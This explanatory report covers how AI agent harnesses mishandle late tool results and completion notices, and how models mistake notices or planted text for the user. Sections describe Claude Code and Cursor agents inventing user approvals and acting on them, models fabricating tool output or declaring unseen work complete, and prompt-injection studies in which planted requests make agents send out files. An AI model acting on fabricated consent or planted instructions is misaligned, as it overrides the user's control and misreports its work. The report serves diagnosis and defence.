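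The user therefore received a reply about the background task, with a note that the model was still waiting for an answer. timvisher-dd reproduced the fault in all three runs without the fix. The misplaced reply came back in one millisecond, too quickly for a model to have read the user's message. With the proposed fix, all three runs acted on the "yes", after 9 to 19 seconds. Six runs by the person who wrote the fix are a small test, but the recorded order of messages fully explains the result.

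The underlying cause was that Anthropic's kit held back the final `result` while background subagents were running, but not while background shell commands were. Claude Code's own terminal display hid the problem because it shows the model's extra turns as they happen.

Under the proposed fix, the adapter would pause very briefly after each `result` and check the kit's private queue for a completion notice. If it found one, it would keep reading until the extra turn ended. A notice that arrives after the pause can still leak into the next prompt, and timvisher-dd says a proper solution requires changing Anthropic's kit. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

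It also addresses a fault in which results were reported too early. After each tool call, Anthropic's kit runs a hook, which is code that the adapter supplies to report the result to the front end. The kit ran this hook about 42 milliseconds before the adapter registered the callback for that call. For calls made by subagents, the gap was ten seconds to more than a minute. The adapter looked up the right id, found no entry and lost the update. timvisher-dd's fix keeps the early report until the callback exists and discards any report still unclaimed after five minutes.

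ACP's designers have since changed the assumption behind the leak. The original version allowed updates outside a turn, but the designers acknowledge that this often confused implementers, who built their software around turns that a user starts. *Prompt lifecycle* describes the new version, in which the response to a prompt means only that the agent has added the user's message to the conversation. The response contains that message's id. The agent sends its output separately and can begin work without a prompt, for instance after a background task ends. A front end that follows these rules therefore can't assume that the next output answers the prompt.

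Joshi's card S3 requires that each message sent during a turn reach the model in exactly one request. A message can break this rule if it arrives just as the turn closes. It can also arrive twice if the window and the engine behind it each keep a queue and other agents' messages come through a third. A harness that queues completion notices the same way would have the same problem, and the model might treat one finished task as two.

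### Results without a live session

A harness that reloads a saved conversation has to work out again which messages belong together. On 10 April 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which resuming a Claude Code conversation could connect it to an unrelated subagent's conversation when a subagent's message was near a gap in the saved record. Here too, the harness matched messages by position, relying on how close they were in the file instead of on a recorded link.

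Sometimes the conversation that requested a result has closed by the time the result arrives. The harness could give the result to whichever session is active, but that session may belong to a different task or person. Nous Research's *Completion backlog delivery* describes the rule in its Hermes Agent harness: a background result addressed to a session must have a provable owner, and another live session can't take it over. This prevents results from reaching the wrong conversation, though some may stay undelivered.

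MCP servers have less information for identifying callers, because the protocol no longer has sessions. According to Model Context Protocol, if a server can't tie a task to a particular caller, the task ID is the only protection against such mix-ups.

### When code loses track of the current call

Many functions in a harness need the id of the call they are working for. A logging function needs it, for example, and a permission check might too. Developers often store the id in the execution context, a set of values that follows one piece of work through the program, to avoid passing it to every function. The id can disappear or change when the work moves to another thread or callback.

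In Python, `asyncio.to_thread()` copies the caller's context into the thread that runs the work, but `ThreadPoolExecutor`, which keeps a pool of worker threads for reuse, does not. A proposal on Python's discussion forum, *Make `ThreadPoolExecutor` propagate context at `submit()` time*, shows that in Python 3.14.6 with the usual settings, the stored value was not available to jobs in the pool.

The result was more misleading with the setting `thread_inherit_context=1`. The demonstration stored the value B and submitted a job, which caused the pool to create its only worker. It then stored C and submitted another job. Both jobs read B, because the worker kept the context it had when it was created. This setting is the default in free-threaded Python, a build that lets threads run Python code in parallel.

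With the first setting, the price lookups would log both prices without an id. With the second, they could log both under `c1`, and a wrong id is harder to notice than a missing one. This is an inference from how Python behaves, since the proposal doesn't involve an AI agent. But the same fault has made warning filters fail in tests that used Dask, a library for parallel computing, and Dask's developers responded by writing their own thread pool.

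A Python developer can avoid the problem by copying the context when submitting the job, then running the job inside the copy with `Context.run()`, which is documented in Python's *contextvars*.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, stores this kind of context in `AsyncLocalStorage`. Node.js' *Asynchronous context tracking* describes loss of context as rare. It can happen in functions that take callbacks, or with custom objects that imitate JavaScript's built-in promises. The stored value is then undefined. Two experimental methods can instead spread one call's context to other work.

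| Language and method | Context that the work sees |
|---|---|
| Python, `asyncio.to_thread()` | A copy of the caller's context |
| Python, `ThreadPoolExecutor.submit()` with usual settings | No value from the caller |
| Python, the same method with `thread_inherit_context=1` | The context in which the pool created that worker |
| Node.js, `AsyncLocalStorage.run()` | The value given to `run()`, including in asynchronous work started inside it |
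| Node.js, some callback-based functions | Occasionally no value |
| Node.js, `enterWith()` inside an event handler | The new value, which event handlers that run afterwards also see |
| Node.js, `withScope()` before an async function first pauses | The new value, which the calling code also sees |

For worker pools, the Node.js documentation recommends creating an object for each task that holds the task's callback and original context. In the documentation's example, the messages between the main program and a worker contain no task id. The program uses the worker that sent a result to identify the task. This is safe because each worker handles only one task at a time. If a developer let a worker take two tasks at once, the second task's object would overwrite the first's, and the first result to arrive would go to the second task's callback.

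## How does a completion notice come to be taken for the user's word?

Even when a completion notice reaches the right conversation, the model can mistake who sent it. If the agent has just asked the user a question, the notice arrives where the user's answer would normally go. In several reported cases, the agent then wrote the user's answer itself and acted on it.

### An agent approves its own commit

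The best-known case comes from nathell, a developer who was using Claude Code to translate a program from Haskell to Clojure. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, shows a screenshot and links to the full transcript. By nathell's account on the forum Hacker News, this is what happened:

1. Claude finished a stage of the work and asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" (A commit saves changes to the project's history.)
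2. The turn ended, and nathell didn't reply.
3. Several background commands finished or timed out, and news of them reached the model.
4. The model's next message began "Yes, go ahead and commit!" and praised the progress so far.
5. Claude treated that message as nathell's approval.

After a question to the user, the harness's next request usually contains the user's answer. Here the finished commands triggered the request, so the model had to write something although the user had not answered the question.

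A commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the same sequence with a subagent in late March. Claude asked whether to commit its work and update the project's instruction file. A completion line for the subagent, which was running an experiment, then appeared. The next line read "Yes, please commit" and specified a new default setting to write into the instruction file. The commenter interrupted Claude after it had read one file, and Claude replied that the message had appeared to come from the user and that it had made no changes.

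Neither account shows the request that Claude Code sent, so neither shows which role the notice had. The *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's code, shows the role used in coordinator mode, where one agent manages several workers. According to the system prompt for that mode, workers' results arrive as user-role messages that "look like user messages but are not", and the model has to recognise them by their opening `task-notification` tag. GitHub events, such as review comments, also arrive as user messages.

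In coordinator mode, the notice correctly identifies the task and its producer, but its role marks the text as the user's. Notices about ordinary background commands probably use the same role, since they have similar fields, but the copied file covers only coordinator mode.

### Approvals without a visible notice

Dwyer had reported two similar incidents before nathell's. The first, described in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), came to light on 27 January. Dwyer had asked Claude to preview an article and list its five worst errors. Claude listed them, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy," and published the article with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

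In the second incident, Claude failed to complete a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question in the user's voice, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and a plan to check the remaining routes by hand.

Dwyer doesn't mention a completion notice in either case, but suspected that Claude had started using subagents more. Dwyer was also running Claude Code with an option that skips permission prompts, so an invented approval could lead straight to a deployment. The harm was small, because Claude corrected the article and published it again.

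In April, Dwyer added a case from Reddit in which Claude generated the instruction "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI chip, and attributed it to the user. Dwyer argued that the harness was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model attributed them to the user so confidently.

Readers disputed this, and some reported similar behaviour in other products and with other models, including on chatgpt.com. In an update, Dwyer described the harness bug as an assumption and reported these doubts, but didn't settle on another cause. Dwyer also wrote that the confusion may tend to appear as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

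### Did the harness or the model write the approval?

The harness could be at fault in two ways. It could store the model's own words as a user message, as Dwyer first supposed, or it could send a completion notice under the user role, which could lead the model to continue as though the user had replied.

The other explanation is that the model writes the user's message itself. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including users' messages. Role markers and further training normally keep it writing only the assistant's side of a conversation. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that Claude misread or garbled those markers and wrote as though it were in the user's turn.

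The evidence suggests that the model wrote the approval itself. In the LessWrong excerpt, Claude Code marked the invented approval with the same symbol as Claude's other output, and marked the commenter's real message with a different one. If the harness had stored the approval as typed input, it would probably have marked it like the commenter's message. The invented lines also don't read like reasoning, since they thank Claude, give it instructions and describe what the user will do next.

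The main examples in the LessWrong post suggest the same thing. Claude Code was running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it, in some cases changing how it monitored them. The post's author and a colleague saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two versions of Anthropic's Claude model.

Missing tool results may have the same effect as a completion notice. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports about parallel calls. If one call fails, Claude Code may cancel the others, leaving their results empty or marked as cancelled. The model then sometimes invents the missing output, and in one report it also invented a user instruction. Users reported that switching back to Opus 4.7 stopped the invented output, which suggests the model contributes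 to the problem. But this evidence is second-hand and comes from an independent developer who sells a handbook on such failures. The LessWrong reports also show that Opus 4.7 could invent user messages.

The harness also contributed, because it sent the request that gave the model a chance to answer itself. The vendor of another product, the code editor Cursor, confirmed faults in both the model and the harness. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a report on Cursor's support forum, describes a session on 27 May 2026 in which the agent, running Opus 4.7, offered several options. A message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" then appeared, with a date, a time and the `user_query` tag that Cursor puts around users' messages. The user hadn't written it, but the agent acted on it.

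Cursor's staff identified two bugs:

- The client sometimes told the model that its previous response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even though the response was complete.
- The model copied the markers that Cursor uses to structure its prompts, including "Human:" and `user_query`. Cursor had not escaped these tags, meaning that it hadn't altered them so that they would count as plain text. The copies could therefore look like real user messages.

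Together, the bugs created a loop of requests that consumed part of the user's quota. Cursor's staff later said current versions produced far fewer false interruption messages. They were still working on the invented user messages and gave no date for a fix.

Instructions that discourage questions could make the problem worse. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage that Claude Code produced when asked about its behaviour, which Milco identifies as part of its system prompt. According to the passage, "The user is not watching in real time", and asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. A model that has asked such a question anyway might resolve the conflict by answering it itself. This is speculation, because nobody has shown that nathell's session used that prompt. A standing instruction also applies whether a person or a notice started the turn, although a harness could mark each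 turn as watched or unwatched.

### What evidence would settle it

The most direct evidence would be the exact requests and responses between Claude Code and the model, because a screenshot shows only how the harness displayed them.

| Evidence | If the harness mislabelled text | If the model wrote the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's raw response | The words appear as reasoning, or not at all | The approval appears in the model's visible reply |
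| The next request from the harness | The approval is in a user message | The approval is in an assistant message |
| A scripted provider that never returns an approval | A false user message can still appear | No approval appears |
| The saved request, sent again without the harness | No approval appears | The model writes an approval in some of the repeats |

Both explanations could hold in one case, if the model wrote an approval and the harness then stored it as user input. The raw response would show the first fault, and the next request would show the second. A developer could test for the second fault by having a scripted provider return a reply containing "Human: yes" and checking whether the harness stored it as assistant text.

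Testing whether the notice's message role matters requires a real model, not a scripted provider. A developer could save the conversation up to the unanswered question, add the same notice under different roles, and send each version many times. If the model treated its own question as approved by the user more often after a user-role notice, the role would be part of the cause. A version that asks the model to continue, without a notice, would show how often it invents approvals without one. Repeating the test with longer conversations would check the context-window pattern.

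This became easier on 14 October 2026, when Claude Code began recording each request's system prompt, tools and parameters in its local transcripts. Anthropic says a shared transcript can now reproduce a request exactly, but Nathell's transcript predates the change.

### What Anthropic changed

For some events, the harness was plainly at fault. Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input, so a program's message could approve a pending action. Anthropic fixed this by classifying the messages as task notifications, which can't approve a pending action in auto mode, where an automated check decides which actions can go ahead without asking the user.

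*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an outside review of 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July, describes similar limits on messages between agents. A message relayed from another Claude session no longer has the user's authority, and the receiving session refuses any permission request it contains. A parent agent can assign a task to a subagent, but its message doesn't count as human approval for an action.

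Anthropic addressed the false approvals in version 2.1.205, released in July 2026. Notices about background tasks now "explicitly state that no human input has occurred", which Anthropic says prevents Claude from acting on approvals fabricated in the transcript. The word "fabricated" suggests that Anthropic thought the model was inventing the approvals, though the change was to the harness. The same release added an auto mode rule against tampering with saved transcripts, which closes another way to forge a record of consent.

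In nathell's case, the new statement would have arrived with the completion notice and reminded the model that nobody had answered its question about whether to commit. This could help whether the model mistakes the notice for a reply or starts to write the reply itself, because the statement contradicts either error immediately before the model would make it.

But the protection still depends on the model reading the statement and acting on it. The statement only makes the right conclusion more likely, whereas code can stop a webhook from approving an action whatever the model concludes. Anthropic published no figures with the change on how often false approvals occurred before or after it. The statement also can't help when no notice arrives, as may have happened in Dwyer's two cases. Anthropic didn't announce a new role for the notices either, so the statement may still reach the model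 inside a user message.

The additions and changes Anthropic listed for 25 September to 10 November don't revise the statement, but several affect what a false approval can do. Since 28 September, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses another mode. Users therefore see fewer permission dialogs and depend more on the automated check. On 31 October, Anthropic stopped users' custom lists of allowed actions from removing auto mode's built-in rule about prompts from scheduled tasks.

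The strongest protection in these notes is optional. Since 19 October, mods (plugins that change how Claude Code behaves) have been able to set `decider: "person"` for an action, which requires approval from the permission dialog or the application running Claude Code. If nobody is available to ask, Claude Code refuses the action. An invented "yes" in the conversation doesn't count as approval, because the harness doesn't check the conversation for consent.

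### Why not send notices as system messages?

Anthropic's API now has an alternative to the user role for such notices. The company's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how an application can add a system message partway through a conversation, for instance to report that files have changed or that a shell exited with status 137. The model treats a system message as coming from the application's operator, so a notice sent this way would not appear to be the user's reply.

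aleksandaryanakiev, in *[Anthropic][Frontend] auto-extract system messages from messages array*, reports that Claude Code 2.1.156 already placed a system message among the conversation's messages. This caused an error in vLLM, a program for running models, because vLLM accepted only the user and assistant roles there. The report doesn't specify what the message contained.

The feature has a restriction that matters in nathell's case. A system message with content must come directly after a user message, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool run by Anthropic's own servers. When Claude has ended its turn with a question in ordinary text, neither condition holds, and Anthropic's service would reject a notice sent as a system message. The harness would first have to add a user message that the user had not written. The user role is therefore hardest to avoid when the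 model is waiting for the user's answer.

System messages also take priority over the user's messages. Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output or web pages in system messages, because the model would treat that text as the operator's instructions. A harness could safely use a system message to report that a task had ended, but not to deliver the task's output. In coordinator mode, a single notice can contain both the report and the output, because it has an optional section for the worker's final response.

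Anthropic's list of models that support the feature includes Opus 4.8 but not Opus 4.6 or 4.7, the versions in the LessWrong reports. The newer Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to resist instructions hidden in tool output. For these models, Anthropic recommends putting anything the user types during a task in a user message and sending the harness's notices as system messages. It tells developers never to combine the two in one block.

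Other harnesses still mix them. Learn Claude Code, a tutorial on building a harness, puts finished background results in a user-role message, inside a `background-results` tag. *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop* shows Cursor's format, which became visible in August 2026 when a bug placed a notice in a user's input box. The notice had a `system_notification` tag, but Cursor followed it with an instruction, inside the `user_query` tag, to report the result and do any necessary follow-up work.

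## Do models use origin labels when the labels are correct?

A correct label helps only if the model acts on it. When a result arrives late, the model has to recognise who produced the text and track which calls still have no result. Researchers have tested recognition mostly by planting misleading text in tool results, and tracking with benchmarks in which results or events arrive while the model is busy.

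### When style and tag disagree

In an ordinary conversation, the style of a text matches its role tag. Requests appear inside user tags, and raw data inside tool tags. A model could learn to identify the speaker from either cue, and its normal behaviour wouldn't reveal which one it used.

Ye and colleagues separated the cues with role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. Given new text, the probe estimates the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role.

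Ye and colleagues began with gpt-oss-20b and a short conversation about gardening. The passages of reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with correct tags and 83 per cent with no tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the same passages still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text.

The pattern also held for users' messages, which are more relevant to tool results. Ye and colleagues moved the users' messages in 200 real conversations into tool tags, as though a tool had returned them. In all four models they probed (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the messages still scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text and at most 20 per cent as tool output.

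To test whether these scores predict behaviour, they ran 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same planted request to send out a private file, but the text around the request varied. They measured how strongly the model represented the request as user text before it began its reply. The agent sent the file in 2 per cent of the trials with the lowest scores and 70 per cent of those with the highest.

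That relationship remained after they controlled for the claimed role of the surrounding text. The correlation doesn't prove that the internal confusion caused the agent to obey, but another experiment comes closer to showing this. When Ye and colleagues reworded text that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

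Role confusion could also explain why Claude treated its own "Yes, go ahead and commit!" as nathell's approval, since the words sounded like a user's even if they were in an assistant message. This is an inference, because Ye and colleagues didn't probe Claude.

### Tests of newer models

Outside researchers can't use probes on closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.4 because they don't have access to the models' activations. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested newer closed models through their answers and actions.

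In a test called Who Said What, Edelman and colleagues gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. One version placed several consecutive messages from a real conversation inside a single message, so that the content suggested the wrong speaker. Another used random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added imitations of the markers that separate messages. Misleading content caused more errors in GPT-5.4 than imitation markers did. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always answered correctly when the content was misleading but failed when there were imitation markers. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

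A harness may create a situation similar to the version with misleading content even without an attacker. If a tool returns a subagent's transcript or a saved chat log, the result also contains several speakers' messages inside one tool message. A request from the old chat could then look like a request from the current user.

Edelman and colleagues also measured what models do when text in a tool result imitates both the style and the formatting of a user's message. They built a small set of office and household tasks and drew the planted request from the same pool as the user's own, though some of these requests, such as wiring money to an outside account, would still look suspicious in a tool result. They repeated the experiment with AgentDojo, an established test environment in which some of the planted requests are plainly malicious. There they also recorded how often each model carried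 out the same requests when the user really made them.

| Model | Small task set: planted request carried out | AgentDojo: request from the user carried out | AgentDojo: planted request carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% |

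Opus 5 carried out planted requests about as often as real ones, and the small difference was within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 distinguished between them somewhat, carrying out planted requests about two-thirds as often as real ones.

These figures come from a permissive set-up in which the planted text entered the tool result unchanged. Many harnesses escape certain characters first. AgentDojo's default format does this, and with it the attack failed against Opus 5 but still worked on GPT-5.4 at 87 per cent of the rate for real requests. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON and escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the attack worked on Opus 5 at 84 per cent of the rate for real requests. The result had the correct tool label every time, so the default format, rather than the label, probably protected Opus 5.

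### Why an easy task goes wrong

The markers that begin and end real messages can't occur inside ordinary text, because the software that prepares the model's input converts any imitation into plain characters. A model could therefore always find the true role of any text by looking back to the last real marker. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to do this.

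One proposed explanation for the failures is that ordinary training doesn't require models to use the real markers. If style, imitation markers and real markers always point to the same speaker in the training data, a model can rely on any of them and still get the right answer. Its choice matters only in unusual text, where they point to different speakers.

One experiment tested how further training affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers to Who Said What questions. The original model answered every question correctly on unaltered conversations and every one incorrectly on the altered ones. After training on misleading content, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on new examples of that kind, but only 36 per cent on most imitation markers and zero on imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training on imitation markers instead fixed the errors on those markers but left accuracy on misleading content at zero.

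Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report a more encouraging result from broader training in *IH-Challenge*. They trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions from different roles, generating new adversarial examples during training. Its average score for following the right source rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 benchmarks, some of them unlike the training data. Training can therefore make the right behaviour more common, but this result doesn't establish that the model now reads the tags, because a model can also improve by learning what suspicious requests look like. Ye and colleagues argue that most current defences work that way and fail when an attacker finds new wording.

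Edelman and colleagues also used role confusion as a warning signal. The software running a model has access to the true role of every message, so it can compare that role with a probe's reading. They trained new probes on whole conversations made of random word fragments and tested them on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. These probes detected more than 99 per cent of the planted messages that had misled the model, with no false alarms on clean ones. Probes built like Ye and colleagues' were markedly worse detectors, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages from the earlier work with some caution. The newer models' behaviour supports the main finding without relying on probes.

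A harness developer who rents access to a closed model can't install such a probe, but can ask the model who sent a passage. In Edelman and colleagues' basic test, this question exposed every planted message. After the researchers added a sentence telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, it exposed none of the planted messages in Gemma and a quarter of them in Qwen.

### Recognising a source without deferring to it

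A model may detect a conflict between two sources and still follow the wrong one. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models contradictory system and user instructions, using 41 pairs of constraints that a program could check. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10 per cent of these conflicts. It may still have detected them, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a preference for the user can coexist with a readable signal in the activations about how to resolve the conflict. Better recognition of roles therefore wouldn't necessarily fix this kind of failure.

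An instruction's position also affects whether models follow it, and a late tool result comes after most of the conversation. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied where an instruction appeared, which role it had and how it was labelled, then scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted. Swapping one model for another in a harness may therefore change how much authority a role has, even if every label stays the same.

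Ye and colleagues found something similar inside the model. The later text appeared, the less their probe registered it as system text, and adding system tags made no difference. This is a reason to be doubtful about sending completion notices as system messages mid-conversation, at least with models not specially trained for it. Anthropic's models that support such messages may behave differently, but none of these studies probed them.

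### Keeping track of unfinished work

Early evidence on delayed actions came from Robotouille (Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025), a simulated kitchen in which an agent can chop vegetables while something else cooks. GPT-4o completed 47 per cent of the tasks that had no delayed actions and 11 per cent of those that did. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these scores don't show how current models perform.

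*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed tool results directly. Each of its 712 test cases combines two or three unrelated tasks, such as buying shares and creating a folder. The model makes one call at a time and immediately receives a note that the function is running. The real result arrives later, labelled with the task's id, the function's name and its arguments. This label gives more information than Anthropic's result format, which identifies the call but not the tool.

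GPT-4.1 did best of 19 models, but it completed every task in only 38.1 per cent of cases. Its individual calls were mostly right, and it scored 96 out of 100 for choosing functions, a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary calls. It completed 67 per cent of individual tasks. A case failed if any of its tasks failed, which partly explains why the score for whole cases was so much lower.

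The delay itself also lowered scores. Shi and colleagues ran some models on the same tasks with immediate results. Llama 3.3 70B completed 92 of the 712 cases with immediate results and 38 with delayed ones (calculated from their percentages). But longer delays didn't hurt every model. With a delay of two turns, GPT-4.1's score fell to 26.4, while Qwen-Max's rose from 25.6 to 30.8.

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone where messages and other events arrive while the agent works. The simulated clock keeps running as the model generates text. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1 per cent, but scored zero on the scenarios with deadlines. In one, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

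GPT-5 scored zero on the scenarios with pending events, largely because it was too slow. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models were thinking, GPT-5's score rose to 34.4 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. The remaining failures aren't a direct measure of lost calls, because the scenarios also require searching, planning and taking several actions in the right order.

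Zeng and colleagues released the most recent of the benchmarks, Async-RBench, in October 2026. It holds each subagent's report until the main agent reaches a chosen stage, so that every model faces a comparable interruption. It then scores whether the agent made the changes the report required, left valid work alone, avoided forbidden side effects and checked the outcome.

| Study | What arrives while the agent works | Size | Models | Best score |
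|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AsyncTool | Tool results | 712 cases of two or three tasks | 19 | GPT-4.1: 38.1% of cases completed |
| Froger and colleagues, Gaia2 | Messages and other events on a simulated phone | 1,120 scenarios | 14 models and settings | GPT-5 (high): 42.1% of scenarios completed |
| Zeng and colleagues, Async-RBench | Reports from subagents | 200 tasks, each run three times | 9 | Claude Sonnet 5: 45.1 out of 100 for handling reports |

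Zeng and colleagues also ran every task with the reports held back and delivered together at the end. Average task success was 29.7 per cent with batched delivery and 26.0 per cent when reports arrived one by one. The difference is small, and the subagents' work varied between runs, but all nine models did worse with separate delivery. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plans after each report raised their handling scores by only about three points.

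AsyncTool and Gaia2 tested models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra, the first model for which OpenAI documents async tools. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the newest models fail. The recorded runs are more useful because they show how a model can fail even when every label is correct.

### Acting on a result that hasn't arrived

One AsyncTool task asks the agent to find the stock symbol for a company called Alpha Tech, check its price and buy shares. In a failed run, the model requested the symbol, received the note that the function was running, and immediately looked up the price of "ATGL", a symbol it had made up. The correct one, ALPH, would have arrived if the model had waited or worked on the other task first. Shi and colleagues found this kind of guess mainly in the weaker models.

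Newer models sometimes do similar things. In an Async-RBench task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 had to recover a database from an encrypted log. Both began before any subagent had reported, didn't decode the log, and filled in records from assumptions. They produced all eleven records but left one value at 100 instead of 150. Both succeeded when the reports came in a batch. The reports didn't contain the full answer, though, so their late arrival may not have caused the error. The agents examined the log before acting only in the successful runs.

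The same habit seems to appear in the user reports about Claude Code described earlier, in which Opus 4.8 invented output for calls that the harness had cancelled. AsyncTool doesn't confirm those reports, because it tested other models and delayed results without cancelling them. A model can wait for a delayed result, but a cancelled call will never return one, so the model has to run it again or tell the user that the information is missing. A developer could test for the fault by making one call in a batch fail on purpose, then checking whether the model's reply contains details that only the cancelled calls could have supplied.

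A model can also write the wrong label. In another AsyncTool run, a model called the function for opening a folder but gave the id of the share-buying task. The harness would return the result under that id. OpenAI's task handles carry a similar risk because the model makes them up, although the separate `call_id` still ties each output to its call.

### Mistaking an acknowledgement for completion

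Even AsyncTool's published example of a correct run contains this mistake. The model orders Alpha Tech shares, receives a note that the function is running, and then declares all tasks complete without having seen whether the order went through. AsyncTool scores the calls and the state they produce, so the run counts as a success. If the exchange had rejected the order, the user would have received a false report even though every message was correctly labeled.

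In an Async-RBench run, Qwen3.5 27B lost part of the required work by stopping early. It gave its final answer after receiving a validation report, while another subagent still had that work in its own workspace. The harness then shut down that subagent, and the files never arrived. With batched delivery, the same model received everything and passed.

Agents also handle repeated reports badly. In one group of Async-RBench tasks, a completion message arrives again after the agent has used it, and the agent should not repeat the work. The nine models averaged 8.6 out of 100 on these tasks, their lowest score in any group. A run also scores zero if the agent finishes before the second message arrives, so the low average doesn't mean that the agents nearly always repeated the work. The settle-once rule would remove this decision by dropping the duplicate before the model sees it.

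### How much a developer can rely on the label

When style and label agree, models rarely mistake the speaker. In Edelman and colleagues' small task set, every model decided correctly more than 95 per cent of the time on tasks with no planted text, but a model that ignored the labels and relied on style would probably have done as well. Labels are most needed when a tool result sounds like the user, yet the tested models often follow the style in those cases. Correct labels are still worth sending, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave them some weight. However, an action that needs the user's consent shouldn't depend on the model using them, because the harness can check the origin exactly in its own records.

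Labels help even less with unfinished work. Usually no message lists the calls that are still open, so the model has to find them by comparing every call with every result so far. A placeholder makes an open call look answered. The harness already has a list of open calls and could reject a final answer while a required call is still open.

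## When is a correctly labelled result already out of date?

A tool result describes a source, such as a file or a price, as it was when the tool read it. The source may have changed since, even if the harness matches the result to the right call and the model reads every label correctly. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call a result stale if it is still in the model's context but reading the same source again would return something different.

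In their example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which gives free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent uses the old threshold and says shipping isn't free.

Liu and colleagues built 40 question-answering tasks to measure how models treat such results. In each task, the agent read a file containing a planted false statement, and the test program then immediately restored the true text. When nothing signalled the change, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 tasks correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24 and GLM 5.2 answered 15. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files never changed. A one-line alert that the file had been modified raised the scores only to 26, 31 and 23. All three scored 40 again when the harness corrected the old text in the conversation, or removed it and made the model read the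 file again.

A change always followed the read in these tasks, so the scores don't measure how often results go stale in practice. That frequency depends on how much time passes between reading and acting, and on who makes the changes.

### The original file-system race

Security researchers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, analysed its classic form in the Unix operating system. A program runs with the administrator's privileges, so it could write to any file, but it should write only to files that the person who started it could change. It therefore makes two requests to the operating system:

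1. `access` checks whether that person may write to the file `/tmp/X`.
2. `open` opens `/tmp/X` for writing.

Between the calls to `access` and `open`, an attacker deletes `/tmp/X` and creates a link with the same name that points to the system's password file. The result from `access` was correct for the old file, but `open` follows the link to the password file, and the attacker can now write to it. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw.

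According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a bug only if the program leaves a gap between two operations, the second of which relies on the first, and someone untrusted can change things during that gap. The same code is safe if the attacker can't alter the folder that contains `/tmp/X`.

The attack works because Unix looks up a path name each time a program uses it. A file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file, keeps referring to the same file even if someone reuses the name. But someone can still edit that file, which is the more common problem for an agent. When a tool result reports that the README omits an option, the model has no guarantee that the name still refers to the same file or that the contents are unchanged.

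### Why checking again was not enough

Programmers had long believed that no sequence of these requests could be safe. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved this for systems where no single request both checks and opens a file, assuming the attacker can win every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each check and the protected file just after it. Every check passes, and every other request reaches the same protected file, so the program finds no inconsistency however many times it checks.

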